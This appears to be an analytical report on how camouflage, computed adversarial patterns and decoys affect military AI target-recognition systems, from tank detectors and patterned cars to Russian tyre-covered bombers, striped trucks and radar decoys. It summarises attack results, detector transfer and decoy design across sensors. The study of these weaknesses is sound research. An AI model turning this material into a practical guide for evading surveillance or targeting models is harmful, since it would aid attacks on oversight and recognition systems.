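| Test photographs | Number | No camouflage in training | Black bars in training | Synthetic camouflage from text | Synthetic camouflage after fine-tuning |
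|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged | 190 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 85.6 |
| All camouflaged | 303 | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 | 62.9 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| Multi-spectral | 69 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 79.8 |

When the training data contained no camouflage, the detector's mAP fell by 29.8 points, from 86.6 to 56.8. A detector loses points not only for missing a vehicle but also for calling a Leopard 2 an M1A2 or drawing its box around the net rather than the vehicle, so the drop does not mean that 30% of the vehicles were overlooked. Most were close to the camera and plainly visible, and the main difficulty was telling similar classes apart.

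Foliage and netting did the most harm. Stein and colleagues attribute this to how these materials break up a vehicle's outline, whereas multi-spectral covers change the surface but leave the shape largely intact. That explanation is plausible, but the multi-spectral photographs show only four of the seven classes, so the drop from 86.6 to 75.4 is measured across different sets of vehicles. They are also ordinary photographs, so the test doesn't measure how well the covers work against thermal cameras and radar.

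The team then tried to prepare the detector for camouflage without showing it real examples. They used Qwen Image Edit, a generative model that edits pictures according to written instructions, to add branches, nets or multi-spectral covers to the training photographs. The best mixture, 25% edited and 75% original images, raised mAP by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, with no loss on uncamouflaged vehicles. An army could produce such images before it has photographs of the enemy's new camouflage, and so update its model sooner.

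The same mixture lowered the detector's score on multi-spectral covers from 75.4 to 70.9. The editing model had probably seen few such covers and drew them badly. Stein and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 14 pairs of images, each made up of a picture of a real multi-spectral cover and a copy with the cover digitally removed. When they also raised the share of edited images to 50%, the score reached 79.8, a gain of 4.4 points over the original detector. But this new detector scored only 64.9 on all camouflaged photographs together. The gains of 20.1, 14.4 and 4.4 points came from two different detectors.

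A control experiment helps separate the mechanisms by placing black bars, instead of realistic camouflage, across some of the training images. The bars raised the score on all camouflaged photographs by 5.8 points, compared with 13.1 for realistic camouflage. Nearly half of the gain may therefore come from training on partly hidden vehicles, and the rest presumably comes from learning what foliage and nets look like. Adding bars to the realistic images brought no further overall improvement.

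Even the best detector recovered less than half of the 29.8 points lost. The study did not include a detector trained on real camouflaged vehicles, so it is hard to say whether better synthetic images would recover the rest. The sample is small, and the result covers only one type of detector. The photographs also do not show the same vehicle with and without its camouflage, so differences in location, light or camera may account for some of the loss.

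The biggest limit for military use is the viewpoint. In a close-up from the ground, a branch can hide the detail that separates two kinds of tank. From a drone at 500 metres, a truck may be only eight pixels long, too small for such detail to be visible. The model then has to detect whether a vehicle is there, and the effect of a net on that task could be smaller or much larger than 30 points.

### Patterns computed against a detector

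TNO had studied a different kind of camouflage six years earlier, with the Dutch defence ministry among its partners. Aircraft are too big to cover quickly with nets, so in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) asked whether a small patch could hide a whole aeroplane from detection software. They digitally added patches to aeroplanes in aerial images and tested them on YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector.

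The study compares each computed patch with random noise of the same size. When the patch was one tenth as wide and one tenth as high as the box around the aeroplane, covering 1% of the box, average precision was 94.0% with noise and 37.8% with the computed pattern. Computed patches twice as wide and high reduced it to 5.6%, but noise of that size alone reduced it to 52.3%. A large patch beside the aeroplane was much less effective, leaving average precision at 83.3%. A less colourful version of the pattern, intended to be harder for people to notice, also worked less well.

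Adhikari and colleagues expected printed patches to work about as well on a real aeroplane but had not tried it. Another early study, Yu and Chopra's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, used physical scale models. This technical note from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center examined how changes in appearance degrade a network's recognition of two armoured vehicles, the M2 Bradley and the M1064 mortar carrier. The researchers photographed 1/35-scale plastic models of the vehicles with a smartphone. This is an inexpensive way to explore the problem, but photographs of a model on a table leave out most of the distance, weather and dirt that affect images of a real vehicle.

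More recent methods alter the whole surface and try to make it blend in. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory, uses an image generator to repaint vehicles in existing photographs. The new surface imitates the immediate surroundings or something common in the scene, such as trees, and also lowers a known detector's score. In aerial photographs of New Zealand, one detector's average precision for cars fell from 98.3% to 18.3% when the cars imitated their immediate surroundings.

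The patterns also worked on detectors they weren't designed against. Those computed against the detector Faster R-CNN cut YOLOv8's average precision on the aerial images from 95.4% to 19.3%, so an enemy might not need to know which detector it faces. But the software repaints each vehicle for a single photograph, taken from one side, and doesn't model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape or material. On a real vehicle, one coat of paint would have to work from every angle and in any light. The only physical test projected the altered images onto small 3D-printed models. The detector's confidence clearly dropped, but those conditions are very different from a painted full-size vehicle outdoors.

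People are harder to cover than vehicles because they bend and turn. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by computing a clothing pattern over many simulated poses, sizes and viewing angles, while keeping its colours close to ordinary military camouflage. It tests the pattern in simulation on eight detectors and counts how often each one misses the person.

Faster R-CNN missed 93% of the simulated people when the pattern was computed against it. The other seven detectors missed between 40% (YOLOv3) and 96% (Mask R-CNN and FCOS) with the same pattern. A pattern computed against YOLOv8 was less effective, with YOLOv8 missing 67% and YOLOv9 only 14%. Patterns can therefore work on detectors they weren't computed against, but the effect varies widely, and an enemy who guesses wrong about the detector may gain little.

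Yan and colleagues also printed the Faster R-CNN pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers, filmed the wearer outdoors from a drone, and ran five detectors on the video. They conclude that the pattern stays effective as pose, angle and distance change, but they present the rates only in a chart and don't state the distances. They also don't describe filming the same person in plain clothes, so readers can't tell how many of the misses the pattern caused. The simulated camera was never more than 18 degrees above the horizontal, which matches the view from a low, distant drone better than the view from one overhead.

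### From simulation to a real car

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered the bodywork of a Peugeot 307 with matte film carrying a computed pattern. They took 394 photographs of the car with and without the film, from all sides at near and far range and from a rooftop about two storeys up. They then ran six detectors trained on everyday photographs on these images. They had also tested the pattern in simulation and on a scale model, so they could compare miss rates across the settings for three of the detectors.

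| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0.0% → 2.5% |

The pattern raised RT-DETR's miss rate by 50 percentage points in simulation but by only 2.5 on the real car. YOLOv5's miss rate rose the most on the real car, probably because the pattern had been designed against YOLOv3, an earlier model in the same family. Two detectors not in the table, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed the patterned car slightly less often than the plain one. About a week passed between the two sets of photographs, so differences of a few points may be due to lighting or camera position.

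Di and colleagues offer several reasons for the weaker effect. The pattern was originally computed for a different car, and they had to stretch and cut it to fit the Peugeot. Enlarging and printing it lost detail, and sunlight changed its colours. The windows, wheels and headlights stayed uncovered and still looked like parts of a car. The real photographs also seem to have been much easier than the simulated ones, since the detectors missed far fewer cars in them even without the film. A pattern is more likely to cause a miss when the vehicle is already hard to detect, as it might be at a distance in haze.

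In the evening, YOLOv5 missed the patterned car only 7.6% of the time. Di and colleagues attribute this to the camera recording less of the pattern in weak light, but they had no evening photographs of the plain car for comparison.

The results looked more alarming from directly above, but they don't show how much the pattern contributed. In 26 drone images, the labels that different detectors gave the car included "snowboard", "cell phone" and "bottle". The roof carries the full pattern, and no wheels or headlights are visible from above to help identify the car. However, there are no miss rates for these images and no comparison with the plain car. Everyday photographs include few cars seen from overhead, so detectors trained on them might make strange mistakes about any car at that angle.

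These studies don't establish that ordinary nets work better than computed patterns, because their tasks were too different. The TNO detector lost about 30 points when nets were used, while the film lowered average precision by at most 5.4. But the TNO detector had to distinguish similar military vehicles and draw accurate boxes, whereas the detectors in the car trial only had to find a car, with a lenient rule for the box. The comparisons with noise and white patches show that a computed pattern can beat an arbitrary one of the same size, but only in digital tests. A fair test would put a standard military net and a computed pattern on the same vehicle and record both from the same drone, and none of these studies did so.

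### RAND's doubts about attacks on recognition models

Zhang and colleagues doubt that such patterns pose much danger to the US military, partly because the patches in their Jeep trial failed when viewed from higher up, and a surveillance aircraft might be 250 kilometres from its target. They also couldn't reproduce some published attacks, and suspected that the authors had picked their best examples.

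One experiment compared computed attacks with cruder methods on software that identifies speakers from recordings of their voices. The software identified 82% of speakers correctly. Computed, barely audible noise reduced this to 70%, plain static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the computed noise had been designed to fool transcription software rather than speaker recognition. Still, it shows how much a simple change can reduce accuracy when the model has not trained on it. Nets and branches may have a similar effect on models that recognize targets in images.

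The car trial supports their scepticism about whether results from simulation carry over to the field. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), which cites their work, also supports it, and adds that an attacker who can get into the computer system will often find it more practical to attack the software, data or hardware around the model.

That last point helps explain why Zhang and colleagues appear to disagree with *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report on testing AI for the US Air Force. The chapter treats attacks on AI components as a high-consequence risk and recommends that testers carry them out, but it discusses them largely as an extension of cybersecurity and describes strong cyber defence as the first protection against most of them. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out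 attacks through the computer network, so both can be right.

One of RAND's main claims, that an enemy needs to know a lot about the model, looks weaker now. In RAND's own experiment with small photographs, an attacker who knew almost nothing did nearly as much damage as one who knew everything. Knowing either the training data or the network's design, but not both, lowered the model's accuracy by only two or three percentage points more than knowing neither. Recent results on transfer between detectors also weaken the claim, although they too come from digital tests.

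The finding about altitude may also depend on the particular patches tested. When Yan and colleagues computed their pattern for a single size of person instead of a range of sizes, its success rate in simulation was 59% rather than 93%. Patterns that cover a whole vehicle and are designed for a range of distances might therefore work at somewhat higher altitudes than the patches on the Jeep did. They would still fail from far enough away, because no detail of the pattern is left once the vehicle is only a few pixels long. A net that blends into the field around it avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on detail.

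Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different sensors, because a printed pattern that misleads a camera does not affect a radar, but they warn against combining them by simple majority vote. Their example is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. By their account, two of the car's three types of sensor failed to recognise her correctly, so a majority vote would have given the wrong result. The drone system of Wang and colleagues uses a similar vote. It accepts a target if at least two of its three sensors report it, or if a single sensor reports it with a score above 0.75. If a cover defeated two of the sensors, the system would detect the vehicle only if the third sensor's score was above 0.75.

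## Have tyres and striped paint defeated recognition models in war?

Perhaps, but nobody seems to have published a measurement that shows it. Satellite images show that Russia laid tyres on its bombers from 2023, and photographs show Russian trucks painted in bold black-and-white patterns from May 2026. A US official has said that tyres on wings cause problems for many computer vision models, and Russian bloggers say the paint is meant to confuse AI-assisted drones. Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by a count of the targets that a model found and missed. The best-documented attack on tyre-covered aircraft also seems to have relied mostly on human pilots.

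### Tyres on bombers

In late August 2023 The War Zone, a US defence news site, spotted strange coverings on aircraft in satellite images of Engels-2, a Russian bomber base about 300 miles (480 km) from Ukraine. Sharper images showed that they were tyres. In *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, the site counted at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on top of the fuselage, and some of the Tu-95s also had them along the wings. A Telegram channel published a picture of a smaller aircraft, a Su-34 strike fighter, covered in tyres. In *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*, The War Zone matched the picture to a 6 September satellite image of an air base near Voronezh.

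The images don't show why the tyres were there, but The War Zone thought they were most likely a response to a new missile. Ukraine had adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official told the site that the missile flies to the target area by GPS, then uses an infrared seeker to look for a match with a stored picture. Such missiles generally abort the attack if they find no match, and tyres might prevent a match by breaking up a bomber's infrared outline. The timing also fits. Crude drones had attacked Engels-2 repeatedly without any tyres appearing, but tyres appeared within days of the modified Neptune's first strike, on 23 August.

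But the Neptune reportedly had a range of about 400 km, so it couldn't have reached Engels-2 without modification. Ukraine also had Storm Shadow missiles, which also use image matching, but the terms of the donation ruled out targets inside Russia. Russia may have been preparing for a longer-range Neptune.

A seeker that compares the scene with a stored picture need not use machine learning. It can fail because the aircraft no longer looks like that picture, while a model trained on thousands of varied examples might still recognise the aircraft. Even if the tyres did defeat a Neptune, that would not show that they defeat target recognition models.

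Others saw the tyres as improvised armour. The Aviationist's *Satellite Imagery Shows Russian Tu-95 Bomber Covered With Car Tires* (2023) linked them to a drone attack that destroyed two transport aircraft at an air base at Pskov on the night of 29 August. But a satellite image shows tyres on a Tu-95 at Engels-2 on 28 August, so the Pskov attack can't have been the original reason for them. The tyres could still have been meant as armour, since drones had been hitting Engels-2 for months.

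*Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, a CNN report carried by Saudi Gazette, mentions that tyres might stop fragments from an explosion above the aircraft, make the aircraft harder to see at night, or reduce its heat signature. A drone manufacturer told CNN that infrared cameras would still pick out the aircraft. A NATO official quoted by RBC-Ukraine believed the tyres were meant to protect against drones but didn't know whether they would work. GMF's *Caught in the Spider's Web* cites Russian military correspondent Yuri Kotenok, who also described them as protection from drone attacks, a description that could mean armour or disguise.

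These purposes are compatible, and a base commander may have hoped for all of them. But the tyres made more work for ground crews, who had to remove them before each flight and put them back afterwards, and so much rubber on the wings could turn a small fire into a large one.

### What Moore said about the tyres

The strongest evidence for an effect on AI is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. She was speaking at a public event on 13 September 2024, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, published the transcript as *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). Moore was explaining why the people who use a model should be able to label new images and have it retrained. As a "classic unclassified example", she asked the audience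 to imagine looking for a plane from above. If someone puts tyres on its wings, she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

This was an illustration, not a report of a test. Moore named no model or experiment and gave no miss rate. She didn't name Russia either, although the moderator had just been talking about Russian tactics in Ukraine. The word "unclassified" leaves open the possibility that she knew of test results she couldn't discuss, and her job placed her well to know how such models behave.

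Moore had described the effect of tyres on models without saying why Russia used them, but later accounts treated the remark as an explanation of Russia's purpose. On the day of the event, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented it as US military confirmation of the site's own theory. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) cited Moore for the claim that the tyres are intended to confuse AI targeting software rather than to shield the aircraft.

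Her actual claim is believable, since even the plain white patches in Wise and Plested's test made aircraft harder to detect, and a row of tyres also covers part of the aircraft with something unfamiliar. It remains unknown how large the effect is for real tyres, and for which models.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the SBU, Ukraine's security service, launched 117 small drones from trucks near Russian air bases. Some of the aircraft the drones attacked had tyres on them. The Moscow Times reviewed the SBU's footage and saw tyres covering the wings of aircraft at Olenya, in the far north, and of one of two A-50 radar planes at an air base in the Ivanovo region. The other A-50 carried what looked like sandbags. Drones landed on the radar domes of both A-50s.

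Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compared the footage with satellite images and concluded that the attack destroyed 12 aircraft, seven of them Tu-95s, and damaged two more. The SBU says it hit 41 aircraft. By either count, tyres did not keep the bombers safe. But people appear to have chosen the targets, so the losses don't show that recognition software coped with the tyres.

Vasyl Maliuk, head of the SBU, told journalists that each operator received a target and a specific plane, according to a Washington Post report in Stars and Stripes (2025). Janes thinks the operators probably took manual control near the aircraft. In Stezhensky's *Cobweb architect details how Ukraine’s drone strike began as a Moscow mission*, the founder of the company that built the drones recalls training SBU pilots and controlling drones through Russian SIM cards, but doesn't mention software that recognises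 aircraft.

According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, some drones in the operation lost their signal and then used AI to follow a pre-planned route, and the warhead went off automatically on contact with a specific target. This could have involved visual recognition, but a drone with an accurate position and a recent satellite image might hit a parked Tu-95 without it, because the aircraft has a wingspan of about 50 metres.

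CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* says AI probably helped the pilots aim at weak points such as fuel tanks. It suggests that the SBU trained the software on old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums, but says no autonomous strikes have been publicly confirmed. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases. Here’s How* attributes the museum story to Clash Report, an online news outlet.

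If the story is true, the training images probably showed bare wings, and the attack exposed the software to the kind of shift that Moore described. Even then, a video of a successful strike couldn't show whether the software recognised the aircraft or the pilot simply flew into it. Telling the two apart would require the software's detections, which the SBU's public accounts don't include.

The footage provides slightly more evidence about tyres as armour. Janes describes a drone that flew underneath a cruise missile hanging from a Tu-95's wing. Tyres on top of the wing don't protect against an approach from below, as The Aviationist had pointed out in 2023.

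### Stripes on supply trucks

By the spring of 2026, Ukraine was using the Hornet, a US-made attack drone built of polystyrene, against Russian supply routes. The US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) says the drone reportedly costs $6,000 and describes a campaign that reaches up to 200 km behind the front. In what RFE/RL calls a "choose-and-forget" attack, an operator selects an object that AI may have flagged and the drone flies into it, so one person can supervise several drones. *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* (Khomenko) describes footage from 13 April of a Hornet with automated targeting striking Russian military trucks.

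Pictures of the painted trucks followed about six weeks later. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites a report of 30 May on a striped KamAZ truck. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, found pictures of KamAZ and Ural trucks painted with either roughly straight zebra stripes or swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covers most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. Newdick compares it to the dazzle paint of the First World War, which navies used to make a ship's course and speed hard to judge rather than to hide it.

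The link to recognition software is more explicit for the striped paint than for the tyres. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), from the Russian news site www1.ru, reports that the scheme is an adaptation against the Hornet's optical systems. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), Modern Ghana's reprint of a France 24 investigation, quotes a Russian military blogger who described the stripes as an attempt to confuse drone guidance. The blogger could be wrong, and none of these accounts quotes an order or a soldier who did the painting. Still, the stripes appeared soon after an AI-assisted drone began to target the trucks, as one would expect if the army was responding to the drone.

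RFE/RL suggests that the swirls may show the pattern is already evolving. That seems premature, because Newdick had pictures of both patterns by 1 June, and two units may have painted their trucks differently in the same week.

### Why the paint might work

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint moves trucks "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the training images. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy gave much the same explanation, provided the patterns are absent from the drone's training data. The stripes partly cover the trucks' dark green paint, which would be an obvious cue for a detector of Russian trucks.

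Both experts reasoned from how such models learn, and neither described a trial with a striped truck. The trial by Di and colleagues gives their claims only mixed support, because the computed pattern raised miss rates much less on a real car than in simulation. Nobody has suggested that the Russian painters used a detector to compute their stripes. However, the car was close and easy to recognise, and a truck seen from a drone may not be.

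Distance could also weaken the effect. In the example of a drone 500 metres from a road, each pixel that reached the model covered about 90 cm. If the stripes are 30 cm wide, each pixel blends about three of them, and the model receives an image of a plain, greyish truck. The change of colour might still lower the score, or it might make the truck stand out better from a dark road. The pattern appears only within about 170 metres, where each stripe is at least one pixel wide. A better camera would extend that distance if the software doesn't shrink the image too much.

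This matters because a Hornet's software may do two jobs. During the search it has to pick out a truck in a large landscape, and Newdick presumes the paint is meant to help at that stage. Once an operator has chosen the truck, the software only has to keep track of it. Stripes might not hinder that, and their strong contrast could even make the truck easier to follow. If the camera can't resolve the stripes until late in the approach, they will have their greatest effect after the search, when they are needed less.

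### Reasons for doubt

A thermal camera may not register the stripes at all. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that they would offer very little protection if the drone relies mainly on heat. Ordinary black and white paints have similar emissivities at the wavelengths most thermal cameras use, so a striped truck should look nearly uniform at night. In sunshine the black stripes would warm up more than the white ones, so the pattern might show faintly. Ukrainian drones reportedly use both thermal and visible-light cameras, but the reports don't specify which the recognition model uses. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, quoted in Modern Ghana, said the result would depend on whether Russia combined the paint with thermal camouflage.

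Human involvement also limits what the disguise can achieve. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. Humphreys himself said that a person can easily see through the disguise. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from his Radionavigation Laboratory at UT Austin, reports that remote human operators still fly battlefield drones. An operator who watches the video and finds targets unaided is very unlikely to overlook a truck because it has zebra stripes.

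But human authorisation doesn't rule out an effect on the model. If one operator supervises five drones and looks closely only when the software flags something, a truck that the software misses may pass unnoticed. The protection the stripes give therefore depends on how Ukrainian crews divide the searching between themselves and the software, which may vary by unit.

Ukrainian drone operators called the paint a visual trick with no real effect on the outcome of the fighting, according to the Slovak television report *„Zebry“ na fronte* (ta3, 2026). They have a motive to say so whether or not it is true. The doubts of one of the Russian bloggers who reported the stripes are more telling. He thought the stripes were unlikely to affect the modern algorithms in attack drones, but added that only combat experience would show whether they did.

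Newdick argues that the paint is so conspicuous that it has value only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. He also points out that Ukraine could train a drone to look for the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so any vehicle with them is almost certainly Russian. The stripes, which at first lowered a truck's score, would then raise it, making them worse than plain green paint.

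Such a model would find only striped trucks, though. If 20 of the 200 military trucks on a stretch of road have stripes, its recall would be at most 10%, so it could only supplement a general model. Russia could also repaint the striped trucks once their crews noticed heavier losses. And the Hornets search for targets on roads that civilians use, where, Marijan warns, a model trained too hard on one pattern may react to a company logo.

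### After June 2026

Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply lines continued after the stripes appeared. Michigan Public (2026) reported in late June that drones had struck supply routes, railway bridges and ferry crossings in the previous few weeks, and quoted Ukraine's defence minister as saying that drones were isolating Crimea. Ukraine was still using Hornets by the thousand in September. These reports show that painting some trucks did not stop the drones, but they don't separate strikes on striped trucks from strikes on plain ones. Total strikes could keep rising because Ukraine was launching more drones, even if a recognition model lost a third of its recall on striped trucks.

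Information on new patterns and software updates is equally scarce. The Brave1 spokesman said that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but he refused to discuss specifics. In late November, Haber Vitrini's *Rus kamyonları neden 'zebra' kamuflajıyla kaplı* (2026), from a Turkish news site, was still describing images of black-and-white stripes that military bloggers had shared. It is unclear whether Russia has extended the scheme to many trucks or dropped it. Either would be evidence of whether the stripes work, since an army would presumably paint more trucks if it saw striped ones survive more often.

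### Data that would settle the question

Even a large number of strike videos can't settle whether tyres and striped paint have defeated recognition models. A video of a burning striped truck shows that at least one drone found such a truck, but the trucks that the software missed don't appear in strike videos. It would be more useful to compare the share of striped trucks among those hit with their share on the road. If 10% of the trucks on a route were striped but only 5% of the trucks hit there were, drones would be hitting striped trucks at a little under half the rate of plain ones. The comparison could still mislead if, for example, the striped trucks drove mostly at night.

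The best evidence would be the complete video from drones over the same roads, with every detection and score from the model. Analysts who hadn't seen the model's output would mark all the trucks and could then compare recall on striped and plain trucks at similar distances and in similar light. They would also need to know which version of the model was running and which camera supplied its video.

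If recall were 80% on plain trucks and 60% on striped ones, about 80 separate encounters with each kind would probably reveal the difference. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 of each. Both figures assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Frames from a single pass look too much alike to count as separate encounters. Ukraine has tens of thousands of video streams a month, so it may well have enough footage if enough striped trucks appear in it.

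A field trial would need less data. Someone could film a plain green KamAZ truck from a drone with visible-light and thermal cameras, paint stripes on it, and repeat the same flights. Outsiders could start testing the tyres without access to either army, because commercial satellites have photographed the same types of bomber at the same bases with and without them. Running a few aircraft detectors on those images would test Moore's claim about planes seen from above. The results would be much less informative about how tyres affect a missile's infrared seeker or a small drone that comes in low from the side.

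## How do decoys make a model report targets that are not there?

A decoy makes a target recognition model report a false target by reproducing the features that the model associates with the real one. A plywood rocket launcher needs only the right outline to look real to an ordinary camera, plus a heater for a thermal camera and a reflector for radar. The model can give the decoy a high confidence score because training images rarely include decoys. Decoys have drawn fire in several wars, though most accounts describe them deceiving pilots, drone crews or radar operators rather than models. The clearest claim that decoys misled AI-assisted targeting comes from the commander who set them out in a Chinese exercise.

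### A launcher reduced to its cues

US military doctrine defines a decoy as any imitation meant to deceive enemy sensors or mislead enemy analysts (quoted in Finabel, 2025). This includes a rubber tank, a heater under a tarpaulin or a false radio call. A decoy can differ from the real thing in most respects, as long as the enemy doesn't observe the differences or gives them little weight.

Suppose a model searches drone video for rocket launchers by adding up points for visible cues. An average launcher scores 3 points, made up of 1.5 for the launch tubes, 1.05 for the cab and wheels, 0.35 for tyre tracks leading up to it and 0.1 for small fittings. Launchers' scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the model reports anything that scores above 1.72, which includes 90% of real launchers. A plywood copy with tubes, a cab and wheels, but no tracks or fittings, averages 2.55. If the copies'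 scores vary as much as the launchers', the model reports 80% of them.

A decoy builder is like the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game, but looks for the easiest set of cues to add rather than to hide. A neural network has no such clear list of cues, and the builder usually can't inspect the network. But people also recognise launchers by their tubes and wheels, so a copy that fools a person probably has many of the cues the network uses.

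Decoys are easier to build when they are seen from far away. In the earlier example of a drone 500 metres away, a truck is only about eight pixels long, so a decoy has to match only those few pixels, and its hinges, cables and wood grain make no difference.

### A different imitation for each sensor

| Sensor | What the decoy has to reproduce | Common method | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Outline, colours and shadow | Painted wood or inflatable fabric | Sagging surfaces, no wheel tracks |
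| Thermal camera | Warm engine and exhaust | Built-in heater | Fabric heats and cools faster than steel |
| Radar | Strong echo, and in radar images the pattern of bright spots | Metal reflector or lens | Bright spots in the wrong places |
| Radio receiver | The real system's transmissions | Transmitter with similar signals | A camera finds nothing there |
| Repeated observation by any sensor | Movement and routine | Moving parts, or a crew that relocates the decoy | The same position for weeks |

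Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield* describes inflatable vehicles by the designer Viktor Talanov that contain a heat source. It reports that the heat gives them an infrared signature that looks real "on radar", but this confuses infrared sensors with radar, because a heater does not strengthen a radar echo. The heater also won't make a thermal decoy convincing all day, because a heavy steel hull stays warm for hours after sunset while thin fabric cools within minutes.

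A radar decoy can be much smaller than the object it imitates. One common device, the Luneburg lens, is a ball that bends incoming radar waves to a point on its far side, where a metal coating sends them back the way they came. At best its radar cross-section is

4π³a⁴/λ²

where a is the ball's radius and λ is the wavelength. For a ball 15 cm across and a wavelength of 3 cm, this comes to more than four square metres. A small foam drone with such a ball inside can look like a much larger aircraft to a radar that measures only the strength of the echo. The same ball on a plywood tank would produce one bright spot, which a model trained on radar images of tanks might not accept.

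Some decoys imitate a target's radio signals rather than its appearance. Safronov (2026), in *Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence*, reports that the Estonian company Clarum Electronic Systems has unveiled a device that mimics the signals of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. The device might convince a listening station that a launcher is present, but a drone sent to check would not see one unless someone had also placed a dummy there.

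A decoy's movement gives no information to a model that examines single frames, but a radar that filters out stationary objects may never display a decoy that stands still. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* mentions a Chinese company, JX Gauss, that advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. It also mentions a 2024 Chinese study of how underwater drones could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys, which are used against sonar.

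### Why the confidence score can be high

Camouflage usually lowers a model's score, but a good decoy raises it by presenting the features that training rewarded. Many networks turn a raw score z for each class into a probability with the softmax formula:

p(launcher) = e^z(launcher) / Σ e^z

The sum runs over all the network's classes. Suppose the raw scores for a plywood launcher are 4 for "launcher", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "background". The network then gives "launcher" a probability of 94%, but only relative to "truck" and "background". If the network also had a "decoy" class with a raw score of 3.5, the probability of "launcher" would drop to 60%, although its raw score would still be 4.

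Many recent detectors compute an independent score for each class, so adding a class doesn't automatically lower the other classes' scores. These detectors can still mistake a decoy for a launcher, because their training images of things that are not launchers include plenty of trees, sheds and lorries but probably no copies of launchers.

Better calibration on ordinary test images won't solve the problem either. If a decoy looks exactly like a launcher to the sensor, both produce the same image x, and the probability that x shows a real launcher depends only on how many there are of each. With three decoys for every launcher, the correct probability is 25%, and no training on images from that sensor can improve on it. Decoys change P(y|x), just as captured enemy tanks do when an army puts them into service.

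A model can give a decoy a higher confidence score than a real target. Crews hide launchers under nets and leave decoys where a drone will find them. If the net lowers the launcher's score to 0.45 and the decoy beside it scores 0.90, the operator sees only the decoy at a threshold of 0.5. A unit that strikes the highest-scoring reports first would begin with the decoys, and a monitor that looks for falling confidence would raise no alert.

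### Twenty launchers and sixty decoys

Suppose an army has 20 launchers and sets out 60 decoys. The model reports 90% of the launchers, or 18, and mistakenly reports 80% of the decoys, or 48, as launchers. Its precision is 18 real launchers out of 66 reports, or 27%. Picking at random from all 80 objects would give 25%, so the model's report is almost no help in deciding whether an object is a real launcher.

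If the model accepted only 20% of the decoys, it would report 12 of them, and precision would rise to 60% (18 of 30 reports). Recall is 90% in both cases, so an evaluation that counted only missed launchers wouldn't show the improvement. But if a unit sent one attack drone to each of 18 randomly chosen reports, about five would go to real launchers at 27% precision and about eleven at 60%.

Raising the decision threshold is a poor way to improve precision. In the example with points for each cue, raising it from 1.72 to 3 would cut the model's reports to ten real launchers and about 20 decoys. Precision would reach only 34%, and the model would then miss half the launchers.

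A second sensor could reduce these false reports. If a thermal camera rejected three-quarters of the decoys that passed as launchers in visible light, the share of decoys accepted would drop from 80% to 20%. This assumes the thermal camera confirms every launcher the first model reported, which is optimistic when crews use thermal covers.

The enemy could respond by putting heaters in its decoys or by making more of them. With 240 decoys, a model that accepts 20% of them as targets would again produce 48 false reports, and precision would be back at 27%. Which option the enemy chooses depends on the cost of the decoys and on how many soldiers it can spare to set them up and move them.

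### Tests on real and dummy equipment

These percentages are invented, and there is little public research to replace them with. A useful experiment would show a trained model real and dummy versions of the same type of vehicle, at several distances and times of day, and count how often it classified the dummy as real. Few controlled studies have done anything similar.

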